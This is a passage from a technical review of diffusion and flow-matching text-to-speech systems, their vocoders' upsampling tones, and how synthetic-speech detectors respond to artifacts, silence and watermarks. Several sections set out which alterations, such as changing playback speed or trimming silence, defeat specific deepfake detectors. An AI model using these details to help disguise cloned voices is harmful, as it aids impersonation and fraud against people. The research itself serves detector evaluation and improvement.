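| DiffWave, small, fast schedule | 6 | 5.6 | 4.37 |
| DiffWave, large | 200 | not given | 4.44 |
| DiffWave, large, fast schedule | 6 | 3.5 | 4.42 |
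| Real speech in DiffWave's tests | | | 4.52 |
| WaveGrad, base | 1,000 | not given | 4.46 |
| WaveGrad, base | 6 | 5 | 4.41 |
| Real speech in WaveGrad's tests | | | 4.58 |

Listeners barely noticed the difference between 1,000 denoising steps and six. DiffWave ran the listening test for its fast versions later than the others, so those scores may not be strictly comparable, but WaveGrad's results support the same conclusion.

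To get down to six steps, Kong and colleagues replaced the long training schedule with a short one designed around the steps near the clean end, which they had noticed were the most useful. In WaveGrad, the network receives the noise level instead of the step number, so one trained network can run with any number of steps. A version that received the step number scored only 3.86 with 25 steps, against 4.44 for the version that received the noise level. Chen and colleagues also found that a schedule needs very small amounts of noise at the clean end, or the speech has background static. It needs large amounts elsewhere, so that the noisiest training examples resemble the pure noise from which generation starts.

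Even with six steps, DiffWave is about 30 times slower than HiFi-GAN on the same type of processor. WaveGrad, however, offered a modest gain in quality over the four GAN vocoders in its tests, which scored between 3.92 and 4.34. Chen and colleagues had not fully tuned the settings of those GAN vocoders, and they did not test HiFi-GAN.

The advantage over GANs was much larger when the models had no spectrogram to work from. Kong and colleagues trained models on one-second recordings of spoken digits by about 2,000 speakers and had them generate digits from noise alone. DiffWave scored 3.39, against 3.72 for real recordings and 2.03 for WaveGAN, an older GAN. When the team removed the spectrogram input from a more recent GAN vocoder, it couldn't produce intelligible speech. Without a spectrogram, the network has to choose the word and the voice as well as details that listeners hardly notice.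 However, the comparison covers only one dataset and two GANs, neither of which was an up-to-date design for this task in 2020.

### Denoising a spectrogram: Grad-TTS

*Grad-TTS* (Popov, Vovk and colleagues, 2021) moved diffusion from the vocoder to the acoustic model. Its *x*₀ is a mel spectrogram, which HiFi-GAN turns into sound.

Grad-TTS first predicts how long each speech sound lasts and what its spectrogram looks like on average. Call this average spectrogram *μ*. The text encoder learns it from squared error, so it is the kind of over-smoothed spectrogram that a simple one-pass acoustic model would output. Here it serves as the starting point. The forward process moves real spectrograms towards *μ* instead of towards 0:

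*x*ₜ = √*a*ₜ · *x*₀ + (1 − √*a*ₜ) · *μ* + √(1 − *a*ₜ) · *e*.

By the end, almost nothing of *x*₀ remains, and *x*ₜ is *μ* plus noise. To generate speech, the program adds noise to *μ* and then denoises the result, which fills in the missing detail.

Popov and colleagues tested how much this start helps by training the same network to begin from plain noise. When both versions used 10 steps, raters judged the plain-noise version worse in 94% of comparisons. When the plain-noise version used 50 steps and the other used 10, raters still judged it worse in 60%.

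Their second change was to remove the fresh noise from the reverse process. They used an ordinary differential equation (ODE), a rule that specifies the direction and speed of change at every point:

d*x*/d*t* = ½*β*ₜ · (*μ* − *x* − *s*(*x*, *μ*, *t*)).

The network's output *s* estimates the score, the direction in which the probability of the noisy data rises fastest. It equals −*ê*/√(1 − *a*ₜ), so it carries the same information as the predicted noise. Euler's method solves the equation backwards from the noisy end. It computes the direction, moves a fixed distance in a straight line, and repeats. All the randomness is in the starting noise, so a given start always leads to the same spectrogram. The random version and the deterministic one (the ODE) sounded equally good with small steps, but the ODE sounded much better with large steps.

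| Acoustic model | Sampling steps | Computing time per second of audio | MOS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-TTS | 1,000 | 3.663 s | 4.44 |
| Grad-TTS | 100 | 0.363 s | 4.38 |
| Grad-TTS | 10 | 0.033 s | 4.38 |
| Grad-TTS | 4 | 0.012 s | 3.96 |
| Tacotron 2 | | 0.075 s | 4.32 |
| Real speech | | | 4.53 |

Synthesis time grows in proportion to the number of denoising steps, but quality hardly improves after ten. With ten steps, Grad-TTS was twice as fast as Tacotron 2, which generates its spectrogram frame by frame.

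Two datasets of Grad-TTS speech can be made with different denoising settings. Du, Lin and colleagues (2024) used 70 steps to generate the Grad-TTS speech in *DFADD*, a collection of fake speech for training and testing detectors, while the official code uses 50 by default.

*ResGrad* (2022) relies even more on a one-pass result. It takes the finished spectrogram from an existing model such as FastSpeech 2 and uses a small diffusion model to generate only the difference between that spectrogram and real speech. At similar quality, it was more than ten times faster than the diffusion systems it was compared with, which generate the whole spectrogram from scratch.

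### Flow matching

In flow matching, the network learns the velocity of a point that travels from noise to data. *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024) credits three groups with introducing the method in 2022, one of them in *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling* (2022).

Time conventionally runs the other way here, from *s* = 0 at pure noise to *s* = 1 at the data. Training pairs a random data point *x* with a random draw of noise *e* and picks a point on the straight line between them:

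*y* = (1 − *s*) · *e* + *s* · *x*.

Something that moves along this line from *s* = 0 to *s* = 1 has the constant velocity *x* − *e*. The network receives *y* and *s* and learns to output that velocity, with the loss

E[‖*v*(*y*, *s*) − (*x* − *e*)‖²].

To generate speech, a program draws noise and follows the velocities by solving the ODE d*y*/d*s* = *v*(*y*, *s*), for instance with Euler's method. If the velocity were constant along the path, one step would be enough.

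It does change, because the training lines cross. In the example with two values, the line from 0.5 to −1 and the line from −0.5 to +1 meet at 0 when *s* is ⅓, but the network can output only one velocity there. *Generalization Bounds for Flow-matching Generative Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (2026) gives the ideal velocity as the average over all the lines that pass through the point, so flow matching has a version of the averaging problem too.

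At *s* = 0 the noise contains no information about the data, so the ideal velocity is the average of the data minus *e*. A single full step from there ends at *e* + (0 − *e*) = 0, which is the blurred answer again. For later points, the average data value is *x̂* = tanh(*sy*/(1 − *s*)²) and the velocity is (*x̂* − *y*)/(1 − *s*). Starting from *e* = 0.8 and using steps of equal length, Euler's method ends at these values:

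| Steps | Final value |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 1.00 |

Two steps get most of the way to +1, and three get almost exactly there. Starting points closer to 0 need more steps. Speech is far more complicated than a choice between two numbers, but the example shows why the first few steps make so much difference.

### Matcha-TTS and F5-TTS

*Matcha-TTS* (Mehta, Tu and colleagues, 2023) applied flow matching to an acoustic model much like Grad-TTS. Like Grad-TTS, it predicts durations and an average spectrogram *μ*, but it starts from plain noise and uses *μ* only as an input to the network. It also has a new, faster network. To separate the effects of the network and the training method, Mehta and colleagues retrained the Grad-TTS network with flow matching. Every system in their test except VITS used HiFi-GAN as its vocoder, and the times include the vocoder.

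| System | Sampling steps | Computing time per second of audio | MOS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matcha-TTS | 10 | 0.038 s | 3.84 |
| Matcha-TTS | 4 | 0.019 s | 3.77 |
| Matcha-TTS | 2 | 0.015 s | 3.65 |
| Grad-TTS network, flow matching | 4 | 0.019 s | 3.57 |
| Grad-TTS | 10 | 0.049 s | 3.49 |
| Grad-TTS | 4 | 0.019 s | 3.20 |
| VITS | one pass | 0.074 s | 3.71 |
| Real speech through the vocoder | | | 4.13 |

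With the same network and four steps, flow matching scored 3.57 and diffusion 3.20, so the straight paths helped. Matcha-TTS sounded about as good with four steps as with ten, and even the two-step version did not differ significantly from VITS. Grad-TTS with ten steps scored 3.49 in this test and 4.38 in its own paper, so such scores mean little outside the test that produced them.

VITS was slower than Matcha-TTS in this comparison, although it needs only one pass. Its creators measured about 0.015 seconds per second of audio on different hardware, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere. Firc, Malinka and Hanáček (2024), in *Diffuse or Confuse*, also found no clear difference in speed, with diffusion systems averaging 0.064 seconds and others 0.073. The exception was WaveGrad 2, which denoises a waveform directly from speech sounds and took 17.5 seconds per second of audio.

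Matcha-TTS is still in use. *Synthesizing the Lombard Effect* (2026) adds controls to it for vocal effort and clear articulation, both of which people increase when they talk in noisy places. The paper keeps the model's original training recipe and uses Vocos as the vocoder.

*F5-TTS* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2024) removed the duration predictor and the average spectrogram. Its network has 336 million parameters and learned to fill gaps in about 95,000 hours of English and Chinese speech. During training, the program hides between 70% and 100% of each clip's spectrogram. The network receives the rest, the text of the whole clip and a noisy version of the spectrogram, and learns to predict the velocity for the hidden part. To copy a voice, a user supplies a short recording, its transcript and the new text. The program treats the new speech as a gap after the recording and estimates its length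 from the number of characters. Vocos then produces the waveform.

F5-TTS uses more steps than Matcha-TTS, either 16 or 32. Chen and colleagues ran the output through a speech recognizer and counted wrong words. The error rate was 2.53% with 16 steps and 2.42% with 32, compared with 2.23% for real recordings. Going from 16 to 32 steps roughly doubled the computing time, from 0.15 to 0.31 seconds per second of audio. One likely reason F5-TTS uses more steps is that its denoising also has to determine the timing of every word, which Matcha-TTS sets beforehand.

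F5-TTS also spaces its steps unevenly. By default it places them at *s* = 1 − cos(π*u*/2), with *u* evenly spaced between 0 and 1, so half of them fall in the first 29% of the path. To show why this matters, Chen and colleagues replaced the pure noise at the start with a mixture of 90% noise and 10% spectrogram from the voice sample, then asked for a different sentence. The system repeated the sample's words when the steps were evenly spaced, but spoke the requested text when more of the steps were near the beginning.

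The early part of the path therefore largely determines which words are spoken. In DiffWave, the late steps were the most useful because DiffWave is a vocoder. The spectrogram it receives already determines the words, so it mostly generates fine detail.

### Guidance

Most of these systems could drift away from the requested text or voice, because many spectrograms are plausible speech. F5-TTS and many others use classifier-free guidance to prevent it. During training, the program sometimes leaves out the voice sample, or both the sample and the text, so the network also learns what speech looks like in general. During generation it runs twice at every step, once with the condition *c* and once without, and the program exaggerates the difference:

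*v*_guided = *v*(*y*, *s*, *c*) + *α* · (*v*(*y*, *s*, *c*) − *v*(*y*, *s*)).

F5-TTS sets the strength *α* to 2. Since each step now takes two runs, 32 steps mean 64 runs of the network.

Guidance also changes what the model generates. Suppose that, for a particular text, +1 is three times as likely as −1. The average is then 0.5 with the text and 0 without it. With *α* = 2, the first step moves towards 0.5 + 2 · (0.5 − 0) = 1.5, which is beyond any value in the data. By the last steps, the network predicts nearly the same value, +1 or −1, with and without the text, so guidance has almost no effect. But by then it has pushed most starting points to the +1 side, so the model outputs +1 far more than three-quarters of the time. A guided system therefore matches its prompt more closely, but its output is less varied than the speech it learned from.

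*Towards Flow-Matching-based TTS without Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) avoids the second run at each generation step by building guidance into the training target. During training, the program uses the difference between the two outputs to adjust the target velocity.

### From ten steps to one

A network trained with plain flow matching outputs a blur if it has to cover the whole path in one step. Solving the ODE connects each starting noise to exactly one result. In the example with two values, every positive start leads to +1 and every negative start to −1. A second round of training can use these pairs, so that the start 0.8 has only one right answer and squared error no longer leads to an average.

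Several methods are based on this idea:

- Rectification takes noise and the result that the model itself generated from it, and trains the network on the straight line between them. In the example, the lines no longer cross in a way that forces an average between +1 and −1, so a single step from 0.8 ends at +1.
- Progressive distillation trains a student network to cover two steps of its teacher in one. The student then becomes the teacher for the next round.
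- Consistency training exploits the fact that all points on one path have the same endpoint. The network learns to output that endpoint directly, with matching outputs for neighboring points.

According to *Enhancing Flow Matching with A Unified Guidance Framework* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the speech system ProDiff uses progressive distillation and another, CoMoSpeech, uses consistency distillation. CoMoSpeech can generate a spectrogram in a single step.

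Adversarial training is another way to take large steps. The bell-curve noise in the reverse update is only accurate when the steps are small. If one step covers the whole distance from noise to data, the correct distribution of results has two separate peaks, at +1 and −1, and no single bell curve fits it. A GAN doesn't assume a particular shape. According to Firc and colleagues, DiffGAN-TTS uses a denoising network as the generator and trains it against a discriminator so that it needs fewer steps.

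Yu and colleagues' system uses flow matching to turn speech tokens into spectrograms for both TTS and voice conversion. The original version needed ten steps with guidance and took 0.078 seconds to compute each second of audio. Building guidance into the network cut this to 0.058 seconds. Adding rectification then reduced the number of steps to three and the time to 0.024 seconds. These changes moved much of the repeated work from generation to training, and the combined training took about 90 hours on 16 NVIDIA H100 processors.

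The loss in quality was small. When the system converted one speaker's voice into another's, similarity to the target voice fell from 0.793 to 0.792 on one test set and from 0.730 to 0.722 on another. Changing the training data so that less of the original speaker's voice leaked through raised similarity by more than it had fallen. In TTS, the share of wrong words rose from 2.57% to 2.60% on one set and from 2.22% to 2.45% on the other. All these measurements are automatic, and Yu and colleagues report no listener ratings.

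If such a model runs in one step, it is in practice a one-pass generator. It still takes random noise as input, as VITS does but HiFi-GAN does not. Its training also differs from a GAN's, though less so if it uses a discriminator. It can no longer correct an early estimate in later steps. If its speech lacks the artifacts of other one-pass systems, the reason must be its training or network structure, because it does no refinement during generation. Yu and colleagues' three-step system has two chances to correct its estimate, compared with 999 in the longest runs of WaveGrad and Grad-TTS.

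## Artifacts of the waveform decoder, and whether detectors use them

The argument about diffusion starts from the premise that detectors rely on artifacts of one-pass synthesis. The best understood of these are faint, steady tones that arise when a waveform decoder upsamples its signal. Their frequencies are easy to calculate from the decoder's layout, but finding out whether detectors use the tones is much harder.

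### How upsampling adds a tone

Most GAN decoders upsample with transposed convolutions. Pons, Pascual and colleagues (2020), in *Upsampling Artifacts in Neural Audio Synthesis*, illustrate the problem with a very small one. Its filter consists of three ones, and its stride, the factor by which it upsamples, is 2. The input is constant, with every value equal to 1. Each input value adds a copy of the filter to the output, starting two positions after the previous copy:

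| Output position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copy from input value 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | | | | |
| Copy from input value 2 | | | 1 | 1 | 1 | | |
| Copy from input value 3 | | | | | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Away from the edges, the output is 1, 2, 1, 2 and so on, because the copies overlap at every other position. This equals a constant 1.5 plus an alternation of ±0.5. If the layer raises the rate from 4,000 to 8,000 values per second, the alternation repeats 4,000 times per second, which adds a 4,000 Hz tone that was not in the input.

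Designers can avoid the uneven overlap by making the filter length a multiple of the stride, as in HiFi-GAN. A filter of ones then gives a constant output, but a trained filter usually doesn't. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Tracing Decoder Artifacts for Compact Synthetic Speech Screening*, give the general rule. Call the filter's weights *h*[0], *h*[1] and so on, the stride *s*, and the constant input value *μ*. Away from the edges, an output position that leaves remainder *r* when divided by *s* has the value

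*y* = *μ* · *G*ᵣ, with *G*ᵣ = *h*[*r*] + *h*[*r* + *s*] + *h*[*r* + 2*s*] + ···

There is one such phase sum for each remainder. If all the phase sums are equal, the output is constant. Otherwise it repeats every *s* positions, which makes a tone. In the example above, *G*₀ is 2 and *G*₁ is 1. A filter with weights 3, 1, 2 and 2 and a stride of 2 has even overlap, but its phase sums are 5 and 3, so the output still alternates.

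The rule only matters if the signal inside the network has a constant part, which it usually does. Many layers add a learned constant, and activation functions also shift the average. Gu and colleagues give the example of ReLU, which replaces negative values with 0. It turns a sine wave with an average of 0 and an amplitude of 1 into a signal with an average of 1/π, or about 0.32. Snake, the activation function in BigVGAN, can have a similar effect.

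### Predicting the frequencies

*A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025) derives the same tones from the spectrum. A transposed convolution inserts zeros between its input values, which repeats the input's spectrum at higher frequencies, at intervals of the layer's input rate. The input's constant part has a frequency of 0, so its copies are narrow peaks at multiples of the input rate, up to half the output rate. With a stride of 8, the peaks are at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 times the input rate.

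The filter then strengthens or weakens each copy. A filter of *s* equal weights would remove every peak except the one at frequency 0, but it only repeats each input value *s* times. Short learned filters are unlikely to remove all the peaks, because their effect varies only gradually with frequency.

OpenVoice, a voice-cloning system that Liu and Liu use as an example, has a decoder with the same strides (8, 8, 2 and 2) and sampling rate (22,050 Hz) as HiFi-GAN V1. Dividing 22,050 by the strides that remain gives each layer's input rate:

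| Layer | Stride | Values per second in | Values per second out | Tones the layer can add (Hz) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 | 86 | 689 | 86, 172, 258, 345 |
| 2 | 8 | 689 | 5,512.5 | 689, 1,378, 2,067, 2,756 |
| 3 | 2 | 5,512.5 | 11,025 | 5,512.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 11,025 | 22,050 | 11,025 |

Each layer also copies the tones that earlier layers added, so the finished waveform can contain a tone at any multiple of 86 Hz up to 11,025 Hz, a total of 128 possible frequencies. The strength of each tone depends on the trained weights, and many may be too weak to find. Converting the audio to 16 kHz removes the tone at 11,025 Hz but keeps the one at 5,512.5 Hz.

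Speech also has energy at these frequencies, but the harmonics of a voice move as its pitch changes, while the tones stay fixed. Averaging the spectrum over several seconds therefore makes the tones stand out.

Some decoders replace the last upsampling layers with an inverse short-time Fourier transform (STFT), a fixed formula that Vocos also uses. The network predicts the strength and phase of each frequency in each short frame. The formula then turns each frame into a snippet of sound and adds the overlapping snippets together. In CosyVoice2, a TTS system that uses a language model, each frame covers 16 samples and starts 4 samples after the previous one, so audio at 24,000 samples per second has 6,000 frames per second.

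If the predicted values have a nonzero average, this average contributes the same snippet every 4 samples. This pattern repeats 6,000 times a second and can produce tones at 6,000 and 12,000 Hz. Liu and Liu also found a peak at 2,000 Hz in the output of CosyVoice2's last upsampling layer. If this peak persists in the frames, it can produce copies on either side of each multiple of 6,000 Hz, for example at 2 · 6,000 − 2,000 = 10,000 Hz. The average spectrum of 200 CosyVoice2 recordings has narrow peaks near 6,000 and 10,000 Hz. Ending a decoder with an inverse STFT therefore doesn't guarantee a waveform without tones.

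### The layers cause the tones, not the training objective

Pons and colleagues fed white noise into networks with random weights and found steady tones in the output. The networks included MelGAN, a GAN vocoder with the same strides as HiFi-GAN V1, and Demucs, which separates songs into instruments. Demucs is trained to minimize absolute error and is neither a GAN nor a VAE. The tones were present before any training, so no training objective can have caused them.

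The peaks also stay in place after training. *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (Dugelay, Barand and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which researchers trained one decoder design on three music collections and from different random starting weights. The peaks appeared at the same frequencies every time.

Training can weaken the tones, however. Pons and colleagues trained versions of Demucs with different upsampling layers and measured how cleanly each one separated the instruments. The version with transposed convolutions had the worst tones before training, but it scored 5.35 decibels (dB), better than the versions that interpolated by repeating the nearest value (5.17 dB) or linearly (4.62 dB). When the researchers listened informally, they found that tones could still emerge after training, especially in silent passages and in sounds unlike the training data.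 The interpolating versions didn't have this problem.

A GAN's discriminator could push the generator to suppress the tones, because any regularity that real recordings lack helps to identify generated audio. But Pons and colleagues point out that tones can resemble frequencies in real audio, which makes the discriminator's task harder. They also note that the corrections the generator receives from the discriminator during training pass through operations equivalent to transposed convolutions, so they can contain high-frequency patterns of their own, an effect the researchers considered understudied. The GAN objective may therefore strengthen or weaken the tones.

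A vocoder's training objective and its layers can be chosen independently. Vocos is a GAN without transposed convolutions, and DiffWave is a diffusion model that uses them only on its spectrogram input. A diffusion vocoder that sent its audio signal through HiFi-GAN's upsampling layers would be prone to the same tonal artifacts, so calling them "artifacts of one-pass synthesis" is misleading.

Some GANs are now designed to remove the tones. Pupu-Vocoder, from December 2025, inserts zeros as a transposed convolution does, then applies a fixed low-pass filter to remove the copies of the spectrum that the zeros create. This leaves the upper part of the spectrum empty, so the network fills it with a noise-like signal computed from its own input.

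Gu and colleagues passed sine, sawtooth and triangle waves through single layers and measured the power of the unwanted frequencies relative to the wanted ones. The ratio was −21.7 dB for an untrained transposed convolution and −53.9 dB for the new layer, a difference of about 1,700 times in power. Linear interpolation reached −48.1 dB, but it also weakens high frequencies that belong in the signal. The improvement slows synthesis. On a graphics processor, the large version of Pupu-Vocoder needed 0.032 seconds per second of audio, more than twice as long as BigVGAN. The ratios also come from simple test waves, so they don't prove that a complete speech system with these layers leaves no unwanted tones.

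### Detectors that look for the tones

Liu and Liu built a small detector around the predicted frequencies. It is meant to screen every recording cheaply and pass only suspicious ones to a large detector. In a simulation where one recording in ten was fake, this reduced energy use by 84.4%. The detector takes the first four seconds of a recording at 16 kHz and computes four groups of features:

- **Peaks at any frequency.** The program averages the spectrum over time, subtracts the smooth background, and keeps whatever sticks out between 1 and 7.95 kHz.
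- **Peaks at predicted frequencies.** Applying the rules above to HiFi-GAN, the codec EnCodec and similar decoders gave 23 candidate frequencies. The program measures how far each one rises above its surroundings.
- **Spectral shape.** The program computes 40 LFCCs for each frame and summarizes their typical values, their spread and their changes from frame to frame.
- **Rhythm of change.** It measures how strongly the same coefficients fluctuate at different speeds, from 1 to 50 times a second.

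A set of 1,000 small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the earlier ones, combines the features into a score. The whole model is 151 kilobytes. Liu and Liu trained it on about 80,000 recordings, including fakes from seven TTS systems, and tested it on 86,234 others from the same sources, half of them human. Its EER was 0.021%, the same as that of an AASIST model trained on the same data.

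They then trained the detector seven more times, leaving out one generator each time and testing on that generator:

| Generator left out | EER |
| --- | --- |
| CosyVoice | 0.014% |
| Tortoise | 0.288% |
| Fish-Speech | 1.046% |
| ParlerTTS | 3.245% |
| StyleTTS2 | 3.845% |
| OpenVoice | 5.065% |
| MeloTTS | 6.747% |

Liu and Liu also tested the original detectors, with their thresholds unchanged, on recordings from entirely new sources. The table shows the share of these recordings that each detector classified correctly.

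| Source | Peaks and cepstral features | AASIST |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human speech from LibriSpeech | 98.4% | 90.7% |
| CosyVoice2 | 99.5% | 100% |
| VibeVoice | 90.0% | 100% |
| Chatterbox | 89.0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-TTS | 82.5% | 100% |

AASIST caught every new fake but also flagged more than 9% of the human recordings. The small detector wrongly flagged fewer of them but missed up to 17.5% of the fakes from a new system.

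These results don't show that the tones are enough to detect synthetic speech. Two of the four feature groups are cepstral, and the error rates are for all four together. OpenVoice was also the second-hardest generator to detect when left out of training, although its decoder has the same strides as HiFi-GAN, which supplied some of the candidate frequencies. That would be surprising if the detector relied mainly on the tones. The real and fake recordings also came from different collections, and Liu and Liu did not trim silences or equalize loudness, so differences between the collections could have made detection easier.

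*A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* provides a cleaner test in music, with a detector that uses only the spectral peaks. It subtracts the background from a track's average spectrum and computes a weighted sum of what remains between 5 and 16 kHz. Its accuracy exceeded 99% in several scenarios, so peaks alone can identify generated audio when the detector has learned where they occur.

This detector fails when the peaks move. Dugelay and colleagues tested their own implementation of it on songs from the commercial generator Suno v5. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed fakes and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.998. The score fell to 0.008 after they changed the playback speed by random factors between 0.7 and 1.4, because changing the speed shifts every frequency. Their improved version tolerates such changes, but neither detector works on generators outside its training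 data.

*MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) independently tested the original peak detector on ten music generators. The detector correctly classified 97.6% of clips, averaged over real and generated music, but its results were unstable for generators left out of training. It missed 93.6% of generated tracks after changes of pitch or tempo, but only 5.2% after changes of loudness. Speech sampled at 16 kHz contains only the lowest 3 kHz of the 11 kHz-wide band that the music detector uses, so detectors that work with such speech have less evidence to use.

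The evidence from speech is weaker. Negroni and colleagues trained a small network to recognize tonal artifacts by adding one or two artificial resonances to real speech, and they measured the peaks in the same way as the music detector. On a system from ASVspoof 2019 that they expected to have such artifacts, the network's EER was 22.9%. They then applied it to newer datasets. The scores are again log-likelihood ratios, and positive values favor "fake":

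| Dataset | Speech | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ASVspoof 5 | Real | −0.13 |
| ASVspoof 5 | GlowTTS with HiFi-GAN | −0.22 |
| ASVspoof 5 | XTTS with HiFi-GAN | −0.24 |
| ASVspoof 5 | Toucan TTS with HiFi-GAN | 0.17 |
| SpoofCeleb | Real | −0.36 |
| SpoofCeleb | Six systems with HiFi-GAN or a variant | −0.36 to −0.10 |
| SpoofCeleb | Two systems with WaveGlow | 3.01 and 3.02 |

Only WaveGlow, a one-pass vocoder that uses a normalizing flow, gave strong evidence, with odds of about 20 to 1. Two of the HiFi-GAN systems in ASVspoof 5 scored lower than real speech, but HiFi-GAN speech from Toucan TTS scored higher, so the type of vocoder alone doesn't determine the result. However, one or two artificial resonances only crudely imitate a comb of faint peaks, and the network may have missed tones that a better-trained one would find.

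### What general-purpose detectors respond to

Most detectors can use any difference between the real and fake clips in their training data. In ASVspoof 2019, the LFCC baseline's error rates differ greatly between the WaveRNN and Griffin-Lim systems, which share an acoustic model. This is the strongest sign that the waveform stage affects detection, but neither system upsamples audio with a GAN decoder.

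Researchers can also remove part of a recording and measure how much worse a detector does. Ge, Wang and Yamagishi (2026), in *What Do Deepfake Audio Detectors Hear?*, muted one frequency band at a time. Their clips mixed speech with background sounds, and either part could be real or fake. One detector used XLS-R, and another used the encoder of the speech recognizer Whisper. These are the EERs when only the speech was fake:

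| Muted band | XLS-R | Whisper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 21.2% | 23.2% |
| 0–0.8 kHz | 32.5% | 26.7% |
| 0.8–2.4 kHz | 23.7% | 24.0% |
| 2.4–4 kHz | 24.8% | 26.1% |
| 4–5.6 kHz | 23.3% | 22.9% |
| 5.6–7.2 kHz | 24.7% | 24.9% |
| 7.2–8 kHz | 22.4% | 28.4% |

The XLS-R detector depended most on the lowest band and the Whisper detector on the highest. Both had the same training data, so the encoder seems to determine which band a detector relies on most. Muting the band from 4 to 5.6 kHz, which contains the 5,512.5 Hz tone, made little difference to either detector.

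The detectors may still use upsampling tones. A decoder can leave tones across the whole spectrum, including multiples of 86 Hz in the lowest band, so muting one band leaves many of the tones in place. The lowest band also holds the pitch and much of the energy of speech, so muting it makes any clip unusual. Most of the errors involved one unfamiliar generator. On its speech, the XLS-R detector had an EER of 36.7%, compared with less than 5% on fakes from the two sources it had trained on.

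*SONAR* (2025) also finds that detectors rely on low frequencies. It tests this by removing everything below 4 kHz from the clips and training a simple classifier on the encoders' output. With ordinary encoders, a random fake scored higher than a random real clip about 75% of the time, compared with about 80% for an encoder trained to attend to high frequencies. Guessing would give 50%, so the ordinary encoders picked up some high-frequency evidence.

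Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?*, looked for evidence in time rather than frequency. They combined the self-supervised encoder WavLM with three different classifiers and trained them on ASVspoof 5. A method called integrated gradients estimated how much each moment of a clip had contributed to the score, and three researchers described the most influential moments in 100 clips. AASIST responded mainly to pauses and background noise, CA-MHFA to individual speech sounds such as "s", and SLS to word boundaries and missing frequency bands. The researchers then checked these descriptions by altering the whole evaluation set:

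| Alteration | AASIST | CA-MHFA | SLS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.06% | 5.26% | 3.98% |
| Pauses replaced by average real pauses | 5.08% | 5.32% | 4.54% |
| Loud speech sounds smoothed over | 17.81% | 5.17% | 4.03% |
| Loudness differences reduced | 6.78% | 7.67% | 7.32% |

When the pauses were replaced but the threshold stayed the same, AASIST accepted 99.99% of the fakes as real. Staněk and colleagues take this as confirmation that AASIST relies on pauses. But its EER rose by only one point, so the scores of real and fake clips must have moved together, and AASIST could still tell them apart by other means. The results for speech sounds fit the descriptions of the detectors even less well. CA-MHFA, which supposedly focuses on speech sounds, was unaffected, while AASIST's error rate quadrupled. Staněk and colleagues suggest that AASIST reacted to the editing itself and that CA-MHFA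 switched to sounds that remained.

All three detectors often mistook heavily compressed real speech for fake, including recordings limited to telephone bandwidth. Bandwidth also affects music detection. Dugelay and colleagues cite tests in which lowering the sampling rate to 22.05 kHz changed the verdict on a large share of generated tracks. Neither compression nor a lower sampling rate indicates whether a person or a machine produced the sound.

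### Shortcuts

A detector that relies on a difference peculiar to its training data has learned a shortcut. Silence is the best-known example in speech. *The Watermark Shortcut* (Müller and Debus, 2026) cites a study in which the length of the silence at the start and end of a clip alone distinguished real from fake with up to 85% accuracy. Detectors may also use the content of the silence, since synthetic pauses can be unnaturally clean. According to *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (2026), the leading systems in the 2021 ASVspoof challenge did worse on hidden test sets without the non-speech parts, and the drop was larger for TTS than for voice conversion.

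When Negroni and colleagues added a classifier for silence lengths to their set of artifact classifiers, the combined EER on ASVspoof 2019 fell from 19.8% to about 12%. The silence classifier gave odds of roughly 10 to 1 for the system with WaveRNN and 8 to 1 for the one with Griffin-Lim. The two scores are close, as one would expect, because the acoustic model that the systems share, not the waveform decoder, sets the timing.

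Silence at the start and end of a clip can greatly affect a detector's accuracy. Müller and Debus trained AASIST on ASVspoof 2019 after trimming this silence, and its EER was 13.8%, compared with the 0.83% that its creators reported. Differences in training may explain part of the gap. Two other detectors, trained and tested with the same trimming, had EERs between 5.4% and 10.8%, so the trimmed speech still contains plenty of evidence of whether it is fake.

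Müller and Debus's main experiment concerns watermarks, the inaudible signals that some companies add to synthetic speech to make it identifiable. Chatterbox adds one called PerTh by default. If a training set contains marked fakes and unmarked real speech, a detector can learn to recognize the watermark instead of the synthesis. To test this, the researchers trained two versions of AASIST on the trimmed clips, one with the training set unchanged and one with PerTh added to every fake.

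| Test clips with a watermark | EER, trained without watermarks | EER, trained with marked fakes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fakes only | 10.7% | 0.7% |
| None | 13.8% | 31.2% |
| Real speech only | 16.4% | 74.6% |
| Both | 12.9% | 17.4% |

When AASIST was trained on watermarked fakes, it scored almost perfectly if the test fakes were also watermarked, but its EER rose to 31.2% if they weren't. When the watermark was on the real speech instead, the detector mostly ranked real clips as more fake than the fakes. Training on watermarked and unwatermarked copies of both real and fake speech largely solved the problem, with an EER of 14.4% on unwatermarked clips.

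An upsampling tone can act as an accidental watermark, since it can be present in all the speech from one type of decoder and is absent from real recordings. If all the fakes in a detector's training data have the same tone, the detector may learn little else. It would then do badly on diffusion speech without the tone, and equally badly on speech from a GAN decoder with different strides.

A detector can rely on a shortcut and still catch fakes that lack it. Müller and Debus also tested a commercial detector whose training data contained many fakes with the PerTh watermark. Adding PerTh to 100 real English recordings raised the share it flagged as fake from 4% to 13%, but the detector still caught nearly all the fakes without a watermark. Müller and Debus attribute this to its larger training set, from which it had also learned genuine traces of synthesis.

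## Where the denoising sits in a real system, and which stage gives a fake away

Most TTS systems that use diffusion use it for only one stage. If a diffusion model generates a spectrogram and a GAN vocoder turns it into a waveform, the vocoder adds its artifacts after the last denoising step, and no later step removes them. The second premise of the argument about diffusion, that diffusion speech lacks the artifacts of one-pass synthesis, therefore depends on what the system denoises.

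### What the network denoises

The table lists ten systems that use diffusion or flow matching, with VITS for contrast.

| System | What it generates by denoising | What produces the waveform |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-TTS | Mel spectrogram | HiFi-GAN |
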